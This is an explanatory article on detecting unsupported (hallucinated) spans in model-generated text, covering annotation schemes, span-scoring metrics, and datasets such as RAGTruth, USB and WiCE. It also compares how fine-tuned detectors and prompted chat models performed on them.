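# Detecting unsupported spans in generated text: annotation, task design, and fine-tuned models against prompted chat models

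## What an unsupported span is, and how finding one is set up and scored

An unsupported span is an unbroken stretch of characters in a machine-written text that the text's source contradicts or gives no grounds for. Many papers call it a hallucinated span. The source may be a news article that a language model has summarised, passages that a search engine returned for a question, a table of restaurant data, or a piece of code. Unsupported span detection is the task of marking exactly where these spans occur, and a program that looks for them is called a detector.

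Researchers look for unsupported spans because a generated text is often right except for a few words. A verdict on a whole summary can indicate an error but not its location. If the unsupported phrase is marked, an editor can check, correct or delete it. The task took shape in 2020, and much of the work since then has compared fairly small models trained for this one job with large general chat models prompted to do it. To understand those comparisons, readers need to know what each detector had to produce and how the experimenters scored it, because the same output can get zero under one scoring method and full marks under another.

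In a made-up example used throughout, the source reads, "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries two rail lines." A model answers a question about the bridge with "The bridge opened in 1932, cost $4 million and carries four rail lines." The source does not support two spans in the answer, "cost $4 million" and "four".

### Support by the source and truth in the world

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the task. The inputs are a text, a source, a set of categories and the annotation guidelines. The output is a list of annotations, each with a start position, an end position, a category and, optionally, a reason. The simplest datasets have a single category, "unsupported".

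Other papers classify unsupported spans by how the support fails. In the bridge answer, the source contradicts "four" and doesn't mention cost. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of model answers with human labels, calls the first a conflict and the second baseless information, and grades each as evident or subtle. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) had earlier called them intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) uses "intrinsic" in nearly the opposite sense, for errors that come from the model's own stored knowledge.

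Whether a span is supported depends on the source, not on whether the span is true. Even if the bridge really did cost $4 million, the span is unsupported because nobody could learn the figure from the source. In a real example from Maynez and colleagues, a model's summary of a news article about the contest for London mayor calls it the "2016" election. The year is correct but unsupported, because the article never mentions it. Conversely, if the source has the opening date wrong and the answer copies it, the answer is false but fully supported.

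Researchers disagree on how to treat statements that are true but unsupported. Niu and colleagues count them as errors because a model's stored facts may be out of date and people who build retrieval systems usually tell the model to stick to the passages. They add a flag, "implicit_true", so that others can exclude those spans. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, instead had annotators mark what was false in the world. If a system with no fixture data writes in a basketball report that the Suns will play the Celtics next, the sentence counts as an error only if the Suns are playing someone else. Thomson and Reiter thought this was closer to what users want and easier for annotators who already know the sport. Maynez and colleagues marked every unsupported span but argued that a summary may keep one if it is true and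 makes the summary better.

Whether spans are labeled by support in the source or by truth in the world affects any comparison of detectors. A detector that sees only the source cannot tell whether an unsupported claim happens to be true. If the labels are based on truth in the world, flagging a true but unsupported claim counts as a false alarm that the detector could not have avoided.

Even when truth is set aside, it can be unclear whether the source supports a span. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer count as supported, but annotators have to decide where inference stops. For example, an article might mention Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States without connecting them. Maynez and colleagues treat "President Obama" in a summary of that article as an unsupported span. In the restaurant data behind part of RAGTruth, some fields are empty, and models tended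 to treat an empty field as "no". Niu and colleagues label these cases as baseless information, again with a separate flag.

Omissions are also hard to label because a missing word has no characters to mark. If "this is not a book" becomes "this is a book", *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (Zhou, Neubig and colleagues, 2020) labels the words "this is". It does not label output that merely omits part of the source.

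### Encoders, encoder-decoders and chat models

Most models in this field are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differ in what they do with the sequence.

Encoders such as BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT read the whole text and compute a list of numbers for each token, based on the words to its left and right. They don't generate text. To make an encoder a detector, an engineer adds a small layer that turns each token's numbers into a label, and trains the whole model on labelled examples. Input length was the obstacle for a long time, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and Kovács and Recski counted an average of 801 tokens per RAGTruth example, including the source. ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens.

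An encoder-decoder, such as BART or T5, has an encoder that reads an input text and a decoder that writes an output text token by token. BART was trained to restore damaged sentences.

A decoder-only model has just the writing half, which continues whatever text it is given. Maynez and colleagues describe giving an early GPT model an article followed by the prompt "TL;DR" and taking what it wrote next as the summary. Chat models are decoder-only models with further training in following instructions. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) point out in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that such models have no built-in way to refer to a place in their input. They can only write more text, and another program must work out which characters in the input that text refers to.

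Fine-tuned detectors are usually encoders and prompted ones are usually chat models, but a model's training and its architecture are separate choices. Niu and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, a decoder-only model, to write out the unsupported spans of an answer. A comparison of a fine-tuned encoder with a prompted chat model therefore varies both architecture and training, and usually size as well.

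### Three forms of output

An encoder naturally outputs a label for every token, which researchers call token classification. For LettuceDetect, Kovács and Recski join the source, question and answer into one sequence and train the model on only the labels of the answer's tokens, 0 for supported and 1 for unsupported. The trained model gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported, and the program joins consecutive tokens above 0.5 into a span. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, define their detector the same way, but it looks for mistakes in mathematical reasoning, where there is no source document. Changing the threshold makes the same trained model flag more or fewer tokens.

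Labels of 0 and 1 merge two adjacent errors into a single span. The older BIO scheme avoids this with three tags: B for the first token of a span, I for each later token in the span, and O for every token outside a span. In the bridge answer, "cost" gets B, "$4" and "million" get I, "four" gets B, and every other word gets O. If the answer had read "cost $4 million four times over", with a separate error starting at "four", a second B would separate the two errors.

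A chat model more often returns a list of quotations. Kasner and colleagues ask for the list in JSON, a standard format for structured data. In each entry, the model first writes a reason, then gives the quoted text and an error category. A perfect list for the bridge answer would quote "cost $4 million" and "four". A program then searches the answer for each quotation. This goes wrong when the model misquotes, or when the quoted word occurs twice and only one occurrence is unsupported. Min and colleagues used chat models to produce training labels, and had to send the raw quotations to another model for repair until each matched the text exactly. This worked for 98.1% of the quotations on average.

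The last form is a corrected text. The detector rewrites the answer so that the source supports it, and a program compares the two versions and marks as unsupported whatever the detector deleted or replaced. For the bridge, the ideal correction is "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries two rail lines." The comparison shows that ", cost $4 million" was deleted and "four" was replaced with "two". The reader also gets a corrected answer. However, the comparison marks changes of style as well as corrections. Even in this example it marks a comma. If a model wrote "Opened in 1932, the bridge carries two rail lines", it would fix both errors, but the comparison would also mark supported words at the start of the sentence.

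### Natural, induced and injected errors

A dataset also needs texts that contain errors, and there are three ways to get them. In *Mycelium*, a study of how datasets shape detection scores, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue that the choice of method determines which kinds of error a detector learns and encounters.

Natural errors are those that models make while trying to do the task correctly. For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues gave six models a source and a plain instruction, then paid people to mark the unsupported spans in the responses. Such errors are the closest to what a detector will face in use, but collecting them is expensive and good models make few. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that in RAGTruth's question-answering part, 51.2% of answers from Llama-2-7B were faulty, compared with 4.4% from GPT-4, a 2023 model.

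Researchers induce errors by making a model's task harder than necessary. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages, then asked other models the questions without showing them the passages. The models had to answer from memory and got many of the questions wrong. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the passage and the reference answer, and marked the discrepancies. The mistakes are genuine because no one planned them, but they are failures of recall. A model that has the passage is more likely to misread, over-generalise or embellish. The 2025 paper lists its data as natural, but a year later Belikova and Rykov, who both co-wrote it, called the same data semi-natural.

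Injected errors are errors put into a correct text on purpose. For example, "two" is blanked out of the sentence "carries two rail lines" and a model fills the gap. If it writes "four", the position of the error is known without anyone having to look for it. This method takes little work and can produce any number of examples of any type. However, a detector may learn patterns specific to the procedure, for instance that an error is a single noun that fits its sentence slightly badly, and then miss the errors that models make on their own.

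Either people or a model can label the errors, whether those errors are natural or induced. People labelled the natural errors in RAGTruth, and a model labelled the induced errors in Rykov and colleagues' data. In both cases, experimenters call the resulting annotations gold labels and score a detector's output against them.

### Four scores for one prediction

Suppose a detector marks "$4 million" and "four rail lines" in the bridge answer. Most people would say it found both errors but marked too little text for one and too much for the other, and its score depends on how the measure treats such partial matches.

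All four measures here build on precision and recall. Precision is the share of what the detector marked that was correct, and recall is the share of what it should have marked that it found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low.

Exact-span F1 treats each span as a unit and accepts it only if both ends match. With m exact matches among p predicted and g gold spans:

exact-span F1 = 2m / (p + g)

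The character scores ignore where one span stops and another starts. They pool all the marked characters, P for the prediction and G for the gold label, and measure the overlap:

character precision = |P ∩ G| / |P|, and character recall = |P ∩ G| / |G|

character F1 = 2 |P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)

character IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

IoU stands for intersection over union: the characters that both marked, divided by the characters that either marked. Response-level F1 throws location away altogether. A response counts as faulty if it has at least one gold span, and as flagged if the detector marks anything in it. With TP faulty responses flagged, FP sound responses flagged and FN faulty responses missed:

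response-level F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the bridge answer, the gold spans cover 19 characters (15 and 4, counting spaces) and the predicted spans cover 25 (10 and 15). They share 14 characters, the 10 of "$4 million" and the 4 of "four". The gold and predicted spans together therefore cover 19 + 25 − 14 = 30 characters.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | 2 × 0 / (2 + 2) | 0 |
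| Character IoU | 14 / 30 | 0.47 |
| Character F1 | 2 × 14 / (25 + 19) | 0.64 |
| Response level | faulty, and flagged | correct |

For any single text, the two character scores are related by F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 is never lower than IoU and both rank two detectors the same way. An IoU of 0.47 in one paper and an F1 of 0.64 in another may therefore describe identical output. The relationship is looser over a whole dataset, because some authors average the scores of individual texts and others pool all the characters first, which gives long texts more weight.

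"F1 with credit for overlap" can also refer to more than one formula. Semin and colleagues pool characters, as above. Kasner and colleagues, a group that includes two of the same three people, calculate the overlap for each span and then average over spans, so a short span counts as much as a long one. Under their formula, the bridge prediction has a precision of 0.63, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.72.

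Exact-span F1 is a strict measure, and people do badly on it as well. Belikova and Rykov scored each annotator against the majority of the others, using texts that several annotators had marked. The averages were 0.29 for exact-span F1, 0.56 for character IoU and 0.65 for character F1. Annotators disagree about where an error begins and ends, so exact-span F1 partly measures whether a system shares the annotator's habits.

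Response-level F1 has a different flaw, in that a detector with no skill can score high. If a share s of the responses contains an unsupported span, a detector that flags every response has a recall of 1, a precision of s, and an F1 of 2s / (1 + s). In RAGTruth, s is 29.1% for question-answering responses and 68.6% for texts written from restaurant data, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.45 and 0.81, respectively. A response-level F1 therefore means little unless it is compared with this baseline.

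Texts with no errors need a separate scoring rule, because with no gold spans and no predicted spans, every overlap formula gives zero divided by zero. When at least one side is empty, Kasner and colleagues use the score 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of spans on the other side. The score is 1 if both sides are empty, 0.5 for one false alarm, and lower for more. For clean texts, Min and colleagues report the share of tokens that the detector leaves unmarked. This share needs to be read alongside a score on faulty texts, because a detector can do well on it by marking almost nothing. On a set of mathematics problems, a small model without special training marked so little that it left 98.9% of the tokens in clean solutions unmarked, but its token-level F1 on the faulty solutions was 0.10.

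### The work of 2020 and 2021

Later papers build on the definition of a hallucinated span from Maynez and colleagues, who measured how often summarising systems make things up. They used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with a one-sentence summary. For 500 of the articles, three trained annotators read the BBC's summary and one from each of four systems, 2,500 summaries in all, and marked each unsupported span as intrinsic or extrinsic. Counting only words that all three marked, between 73% and 79% of the systems' summaries contained an unsupported span.

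Of the BBC's own summaries, 77% also contained unsupported spans. The "summary" in XSum is the article's opening sentence, which the journalist wrote as an introduction and which often contains facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. Systems trained on such pairs learn to add information too, but unlike the journalists' additions, more than 90% of their extrinsic hallucinations were false. These rates come from this dataset and from systems no longer in use. The work's lasting contributions were the span definition and the annotated summaries, which Zhou and colleagues reused within months. Maynez and colleagues also found that the standard automatic measures of summary quality, which compare a summary's wording with a reference, barely correlated with faithfulness (a rank correlation of 0.20 at best). The output of a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another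 did better, at 0.43.

Thomson and Reiter studied factual errors in basketball stories that computers write from game statistics. They took 21 stories, averaging 289 words, from three systems and asked three crowd workers to mark every error, name its type and supply the correction. Suitable workers were hard to find. Of the 18 who tried the qualifying test, ten made no effort and four failed. The three who did the main job agreed well on error types. Taking the majority view gave 418 errors, about 20 per story, including 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names and 80 wrong words.

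Thomson and Reiter also found that the same error can be validly marked in more than one way, a problem no scoring formula removes. Suppose Lou Williams scored 14 points with 1 rebound and Solomon Hill scored 30 with 6, but the story credits Williams with 30 and 6. An annotator can mark both numbers or just the name. Thomson and Reiter told their annotators to choose whichever needed fewer marks, here the name. A detector that marks the numbers instead has also identified the error correctly, but it scores zero on that error by every measure above except the response-level one.

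Each story cost about $30 to annotate and took half an hour of a researcher's time, so the labels were meant as a standard for testing cheaper methods, not for routine use. Thomson and Reiter tested one such method, an established metric that extracts facts from the text and looks them up in the data. It found 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors, and could not detect the other types. They then invited other researchers to do better in a shared task. *Generation Challenges* (2021) reports the results, which the organisers considered a major advance in technique.

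Zhou and colleagues turned the annotation task into a prediction task in which a model takes a source and an output and assigns 0 or 1 to every token of the output. No training data with such labels existed, so they made some by injecting errors into correct target sentences. They deleted or scrambled some of the words in each sentence and gave the damaged version to BART without the source. BART produced a fluent sentence, with made-up content where the damaged version gave too little information. They then used an edit-distance calculation, which finds the smallest set of changes that turns one sentence into the other, to identify the words that differed from the original, and labelled those words 1. They fine-tuned two encoders on this data, RoBERTa for summaries and its multilingual relative XLM-R for translations. They tested the encoders on human labels, using those of Maynez and colleagues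 for four summarising systems and new ones for two systems translating Chinese into English.

Zhou and colleagues report an average token-level F1 of around 0.6, and their detector beat every baseline they tried. On the summaries, however, it did only about as well as marking every token as unsupported. Annotators had marked between 38% and 53% of the summary tokens, so marking everything would score 0.63, 0.69, 0.64 and 0.55 on the four systems, while the detector scored 0.64, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.55. A simple look-up that flags any word with no synonym in the article came within about four points of the detector. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the encoder's 512-token limit hurt the detector here, because it cut an average of 158 tokens off each article. The translations provide the main evidence for training on injected errors. Only 18% and 11% of their tokens were unsupported, so marking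 everything would score 0.31 and 0.20, and the detector reached 0.66 and 0.42 without any human labels in training.

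## USB: unsupported spans and evidence in Wikipedia summaries

The "summaries" in XSum were the opening sentences of news articles. In *USB*, Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2023) used the introductions of Wikipedia articles, which come closer to summarizing the text that follows. They paid workers to find support in the article body for each sentence of the introduction and delete whatever had none. The deletions became gold labels for unsupported spans. On those labels, the best fine-tuned detector scored 64.9 out of 100, while GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 7.8. A difference in the ability to spot unsupported claims probably explains only part of this gap.

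USB (Unified Summarization Benchmark) has eight tasks, all built from one set of annotations. Four are about producing summaries, for example by picking out an article's important sentences or compressing several sentences into one. The other four are about checking them. A model has to find the evidence for a summary sentence, judge whether given evidence supports the sentence, mark the parts it does not support, or rewrite the sentence to remove the errors.

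### Introductions as summaries

Krishna and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from 1 July 2022. The guideline for introductions in force that June, *Manual of Style/Lead section*, describes the introduction as a summary of the article's most important contents and distinguishes it from the opening of a news story. Under the guideline, significant information should not appear in the introduction unless the body also covers it.

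However, the guideline makes exceptions for basic facts and for details such as birth dates, titles, quotations and taxonomic names, which may appear in the introduction alone. An introduction can therefore follow the guideline and still contain an unsupported span, such as a birth date that the rest of the article never repeats.

USB's errors come from gaps like these in text that people wrote, and nobody injected or induced them. An editor who adds a birth date has usually looked it up, but a language model may have invented it. Many of USB's unsupported spans are therefore probably true, and the dataset is unlikely to contain many of the mistakes that models make when they summarise, such as crediting one person's achievement to another. *GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), which reuses USB to train models that correct text, gives this as a reason for further testing, since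 people wrote all of USB's claims but a detector in use has to check what models write.

The unsupported details are often true, which may also affect the comparison with chat models. Large language models are trained on Wikipedia, among other sources, so a chat model might leave a person's date of birth unmarked because it matches the training data, even though the prompt said to check it against the evidence. A model fine-tuned on USB's labels has been trained on many true details marked as unsupported, so it could learn that a true detail can still be unsupported. Nobody has measured how much this affected the chat models' results on USB.

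### What the workers did

Krishna and colleagues tried out 174 candidate annotators and approved 28, three of whom became the main annotators. The finished dataset has 1,988 documents from six domains, including biography.

The worker linked each sentence of an introduction to the places in the body that supported it and edited out anything unsupported. According to the dataset code from Krishna and colleagues, the released data contain each summary sentence before and after the edit, along with a list of numbers that identify its evidence sentences in the body. The evidence is meant to be minimal, backing every fact left in the sentence and including nothing that could be dropped.

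One of the dataset's articles, which *GENAUDIT* reprints in part, is about the actor Micheal Ward. Its introduction contained this sentence:

> His films include "Blue Story" (2018) and "The Old Guard" (2020).

According to the body, Ward's breakout came in 2019 with the television series *Top Boy*, and he had a leading role in *Blue Story* the same year. Nothing in the body supports *The Old Guard*. The edited sentence is "His films include 'Blue Story'.", and its only evidence is the sentence about the leading role.

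That one deletion removes two different errors. The body contradicts the date 2018, and it doesn't support *The Old Guard*, although Ward was in that film. The worker could also reasonably have changed 2018 to 2019, but would then have had to add the sentence that gives the year as a second evidence sentence. Both edits are correct, and they lead to different gold labels for the same text.

Only one worker annotated each document, so USB has no measure of how often two people would have made the same edit. This is a serious limitation for exact spans, because people agree poorly about span boundaries, though it would be minor for some other kinds of label.

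In a second check, Krishna and colleagues sent about 20% of the sentences back for review, selected by a fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL. Flan-T5 is Google's family of T5 encoder-decoders with extra training on many tasks phrased as instructions. Using a model to find likely mistakes is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but a model from the same family later performed best in the comparison. If a worker made a mistake that Flan-T5 also tended to make, the sentence was presumably less likely to be reviewed. The mistake could then remain as a gold label, and Flan-T5 would be marked correct for repeating it.

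The effect is probably small, because people made the final decisions and four-fifths of the sentences never went back. It cannot explain the failure of the chat models, since RoBERTa, which has no connection with Flan-T5, also beat them easily. The effect is a better reason to be cautious about the smaller differences among the fine-tuned models.

### From deletions to test items

Krishna and colleagues built the span task from the sentences in which a worker had deleted text and changed nothing else. The deleted stretches are the gold spans. Using only these sentences makes the span positions exact and excludes changes of style.

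The rule also affects which kinds of errors the task includes. When the introduction gives a wrong number and the body gives the right one, a worker would naturally replace the wrong number, and sentences with replacements are excluded. The Ward sentence qualifies because the worker deleted the date. If the worker had corrected it instead, the sentence would have been excluded, along with its unsupported mention of *The Old Guard*. The span task therefore probably overrepresents added details and underrepresents contradictions, though some contradictions remain.

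A second consequence is that every item contains at least one error, so a detector's score doesn't measure how often it would flag an error-free sentence. A model trained on these items also isn't taught that it can leave a sentence unmarked. Anyone applying it to ordinary summaries would want to run another check first, such as a model trained on USB's separate task of judging whether a sentence is supported. Error-free texts are common in practice, for example among RAGTruth's question-answering responses.

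The detector also gets help that it would not have in use. The code defines the task as marking the parts of a summary sentence that the *presented evidence* does not support, so the detector receives selected sentences instead of the whole article. A worker picked those sentences to support the edited summary sentence, so they cover what was kept and will often contain nothing about what was removed. For the Ward sentence, the detector would receive one line about a leading role in *Blue Story*, without even the year that "the same year" refers to. It could find the deletion by marking everything in the sentence that has no counterpart in that line. Checking a summary against a long article is harder because the detector has to establish that a fact appears nowhere in it.

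### The scores of 2023

Krishna and colleagues scored spans with exact-span F1, computed from BIO tags, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Type | Parameters | How it was adapted | Exact-span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | encoder-decoder | 3 billion | fine-tuning | 64.9 |
| Flan-T5-Large | encoder-decoder | 0.8 billion | fine-tuning | 58.6 |
| RoBERTa-Large | encoder | 0.4 billion | fine-tuning | 49.2 |
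| GPT-3.5-turbo | chat model | undisclosed | few-shot prompt | 7.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | chat model | 13 billion | few-shot prompt | 1.5 |

Vicuna is an open chat model built by training Meta's LLaMA on conversations shared by users. It has more than four times as many parameters as Flan-T5-XL but scored lower than every fine-tuned model, so size alone does not explain the ranking. Among the fine-tuned models, the larger ones did better, but RoBERTa differs from the two Flan-T5 models in architecture and earlier training as well as size, so the table can't show how much each difference matters.

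Flan-T5-XL also outscored GPT-3.5-turbo on the evidence task, but by a smaller margin, with an F1 of 79.2 against 26.8. In this task, the model gets an article and its summary, and for each summary sentence it has to list a minimal set of article sentences that supports it. The score counts whole sentences, so a model can't lose points for placing a span boundary a word off. The labels still add some noise, because if an article gives the same fact twice, either sentence would do as evidence, but the gold label may contain only the one that the worker chose.

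Flan-T5-XL's exact-span score of 64.9 is more than double the 29 out of 100 that Belikova and Rykov's human annotators averaged against one another. The comparison is rough, because the two datasets differ a lot and USB's texts are single sentences that always contain an error. The gap is more likely to come from the same three people supplying most of both the training and test labels than from the model being better than people at judging where errors begin and end. A model that has learnt whether those three would remove a comma or an "and" along with an unsupported name has an advantage over any person or model that hasn't.

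The Ward sentence shows how much such habits can affect scores. The gold span is a single 33-character deletion, from "(2018)" to "(2020)". If a detector marks the date and the second film separately but leaves the "and" between them unmarked, it finds both errors and flags no supported text. Its character F1 is 0.92, but its exact-span F1 is zero.

### Prompts and tags

The chat models had to copy out the summary sentence, putting an opening tag `[]` before each unsupported part and a closing tag `[/]` after it. For the invented bridge answer, a perfect reply would begin `The bridge opened in 1932, []cost $4 million[/] and carries`, with a second pair of tags around "four". A program reads the text between each pair of tags as a predicted span.

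Krishna and colleagues trained Flan-T5 to write the same format. RoBERTa instead labelled the tokens in the sentence, and they joined the flagged tokens into spans.

Unlike a quotation, a pair of tags shows which occurrence of a repeated word the model marked. But the model has to copy the sentence exactly and put every tag in the right place. A tag placed one word too early makes the whole span wrong.

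Each prompt in the paper's appendix gives the chat model an instruction followed by 16 or 4 worked examples, and Krishna and colleagues truncated inputs that were too long. In early 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo could take about 4,000 tokens, including the examples and its own reply, and a Wikipedia article can fill that by itself. This is a particular handicap in the evidence task, because a model cannot cite a sentence that has been cut. In the span task, the inputs are short, and the problem was more likely too few examples. Sixteen sentences can teach a model what the tags look like, but they give it much less chance to learn details such as whether the annotators remove the brackets around a date.

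### How far the gap depended on the test

A later experiment with the same data gives some idea of how much the set-up mattered. *GENAUDIT* had the models list the evidence and rewrite the sentence, and scored the individual words that each model removed or replaced. GPT-3.5-turbo got an F1 of 43.1 and the stronger GPT-4 got 47.6, against 79.4 for a fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL. Flan-T5-XL's score was less than twice GPT-3.5-turbo's, compared with eight times as high in the earlier experiment, which scored exact spans.

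The scoring does not explain the whole change, because the evidence scores also rose. These count whole sentences in both experiments, with no span boundaries to match, yet GPT-3.5-turbo's rose from 26.8 to 48.2, while Flan-T5-XL's rose only from 79.2 to 82.2. The later experiment used different prompts and a different split of the data into training and test sets. It also shortened long articles by dropping sections that held no evidence, which left fewer wrong sentences to choose from. Some combination of these differences improved the chat model's evidence score. The original 7.8 therefore reflects a particular prompt and a strict score as well as the model, and it is a poor estimate of how well GPT-3.5-turbo could recognise unsupported claims. Even so, both chat models scored well below every Flan-T5 model in the more forgiving test.

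Researchers can no longer settle the question by repeating the original experiment, because OpenAI retired gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the version of GPT-3.5-turbo that Krishna and colleagues tested, on 13 September 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page. The *USB* dataset card links to a trained Flan-T5-XL for each of the eight tasks, and the paper's code repository includes the scripts that prompt and score a chat model, so others could run the same test on a current one.

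Current chat models do much better at detecting unsupported spans in general. Huang and Lane (2026) found in *SHAM-Bench* that fine-tuned detectors lead on the kind of data they were trained on but weaken elsewhere. GPT-5-mini, prompted and allowed to reason, is steadier across tasks and scores 0.498 overall, against 0.518 for the best fine-tuned detector. The benchmark does not include USB and gives credit for partial overlap, so it cannot show how GPT-5-mini would score on USB's exact spans. Its results do suggest that the scores of 7.8 and 1.5 reflect the chat models and prompts of 2023 rather than prompting in general.

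### How many labelled documents it takes

Fine-tuning needed a good deal of data to work well on USB. When Krishna and colleagues trained Flan-T5-Large on 40 documents, its exact-span F1 on three of the domains was between 2.7 and 7.4. When they trained it on 607 biographies, it scored 38 to 47 points higher on the same domains, which puts it somewhere between 41 and 54.

The low scores are about the same as GPT-3.5-turbo's 7.8, though the comparison is loose because the test sets are not identical. With 40 labelled documents, a fine-tuned model was no better at this task than a chat model with a few examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on several hundred documents, each of which a worker had gone through sentence by sentence, did beat the chat model. Someone with a new kind of text and only a few dozen labelled documents cannot expect anything like 64.9.

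Training on the biographies also helped with other subjects. Krishna and colleagues conclude that for some of their tasks the amount of training data matters more than its domain, while for others a small amount from the right domain is worth more. Span detection clearly belongs to the first group. What a model fails to learn from 40 documents may be partly mechanical, such as copying the sentence and placing the tags, and partly the annotators' habits in choosing boundaries. Neither depends much on whether the article describes a person or a company.

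This transfer is limited evidence for transfer beyond Wikipedia. All the domains come from one encyclopedia with a shared style guide, and in USB the same small group of people annotated them. Biographies differ much less from other Wikipedia articles than Wikipedia articles do from medical notes or a chatbot's answers.

### Human labels against rules

Because labeling by hand is expensive, researchers have often used simple rules to generate labels. For example, one might label as evidence the article sentences that share the most words with the summary sentence. These labels cost almost nothing and can be generated for every article. The question is whether having more labels makes up for the mistakes in them.

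For evidence extraction, Krishna and colleagues trained models on heuristic labels and on various amounts of the human labels, from 5% to 100%. The model trained on 5% of the human labels did better than the models trained on heuristic labels. The original training set held 40% of the dataset, so 5% of it is roughly 40 documents.

With about the same amount of data, Flan-T5-Large had single-digit scores on spans. Evidence extraction seems to need far fewer examples, perhaps because the model only has to choose among existing sentences, and a mistake on one sentence does not cancel a correct choice of another. It would be wrong to apply the 5% figure to span detection, for which Krishna and colleagues did not run the comparison. USB's experiments also do not show how many human-labelled spans it would take to beat training on injected errors, the method of Zhou and colleagues.

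## WiCE and ACL-Verbatim: marking the passages that support a claim

Once an editor has deleted every unsupported span, someone may still want to check what is left, and for that a system has to point to supporting evidence in the source. In *USB*, one worker chose one set of evidence sentences for each summary sentence. This keeps scoring simple, but there is often more than one right answer. Suppose the source about the bridge is a little longer:

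1. The bridge opened in 1932.
2. The bridge carries two rail lines.
3. Photographs of the bridge's opening in 1932 show a large crowd.

Sentences 1 and 2 together support the claim "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries two rail lines". So do sentences 2 and 3.

*Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of sentences as sufficient if the whole claim follows from them taken together. A sufficient set is minimal if none of its sentences is redundant and the set is as small as possible. Here all three sentences together are sufficient but not minimal, and sentence 1 alone gives only partial support. If the source also had the sentence "Since opening in 1932, the bridge has carried two rail lines", that sentence would be the only minimal set. Sentences 1 and 2 would still be a perfectly good answer, because together they support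 the whole claim and neither is redundant.

The usual ways of combining annotators' selections, taking their union or intersection, fail here. If one annotator correctly picks sentences 1 and 2 and another correctly picks 2 and 3, the union contains a redundant sentence and the intersection is insufficient. Li and colleagues add that annotators seldom find every valid set and tend to include extra sentences for context. For these reasons, the researchers treat human evidence labels as a reference and interpret a system's score as agreement with the annotators.

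### How WiCE splits and labels a claim

*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) kept the alternative sets. Its 1,967 claims are sentences from Wikipedia, and each claim's source is the one or two web pages it cites, about 120 sentences on average.

A Wikipedia sentence often states several facts, and the cited page may support only some of them. Kamoi and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 split each claim into subclaims, about three per claim. Workers checked the splits of 700 claims and found mistakes in 8.6%, mostly lost information. For example, GPT-3.5 split a sentence about a man who lives in London with his wife, a doctor, into subclaims that kept his home and her profession but lost the fact that they live together. Annotators can't label a missing fact, so Kamoi and colleagues repaired the development and test claims by hand, but they did not check the training claims this way.

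WiCE also removed the easier claims, those for which a RoBERTa model judged that the source supported every subclaim. This filter removed 45% of the development claims remaining at that stage. Of the development claims that workers then labeled, 33% were fully supported, 55% partially supported and 12% unsupported. Because the claims were deliberately selected to be difficult, these figures are a poor guide to how often Wikipedia's citations fail.

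Five workers labelled each development and test claim, and three labelled each training claim. For every subclaim, a worker chose a verdict (supported, partially supported or not supported), listed the numbers of the supporting sentences, and highlighted any tokens without support. A subclaim counted as "not supported" only if the worker highlighted all of it, so a "partially supported" subclaim can have very little support. For example, if a source mentions a bridge but not its cost, and the worker leaves "The bridge" unmarked in "The bridge cost $4 million", the subclaim counts as partially supported. Li and colleagues complain that nobody has clearly defined partial support, and they found it the hardest label for their model to predict.

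One claim that Kamoi and colleagues print in full concerns an airport bus in Montreal. According to Wikipedia, the 747 Shuttle Bus of the STM, the city's transit authority, "replaced the 'Aerobus' that was privately operated by Groupe La Québécoise." GPT-3.5 split this in two:

- **The 747 replaced the Aerobus.** The label is "supported", with sentences 9 and 11 of the cited article as evidence. Sentence 9 introduces the 747 route. Sentence 11 adds that "it" replaces "La Québécoise's Aérobus shuttle service", and a reader needs sentence 9 to know what "it" is.
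- **The Aerobus was privately operated by Groupe La Québécoise.** The label is "partially supported", with sentence 11 as evidence and "privately" and "Groupe" as the unsupported tokens.

Since the two verdicts differ, the whole claim counts as partially supported, and its evidence is the union of the two sets, sentences 9 and 11. "Privately" is clearly unsupported, because the excerpt has no information about the company's ownership. "Groupe" is more debatable, since many readers would accept "La Québécoise" as a short form of the name.

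### Combining the workers' answers

Kamoi and colleagues combined each kind of label differently. They decided the verdicts by majority vote and discarded most cases without a majority, which removed 12.5% of the claims in the development set. Agreement on the verdicts was 0.62 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

WiCE keeps the set of evidence sentences chosen by each worker who voted with the majority on the verdict. These workers all picked exactly the same sentences for 56% of the supported subclaims and 34% of the partially supported ones. Kamoi and colleagues call this high agreement, which seems fair for a choice among 120 sentences, but the percentages exclude workers who disagreed with the majority verdict.

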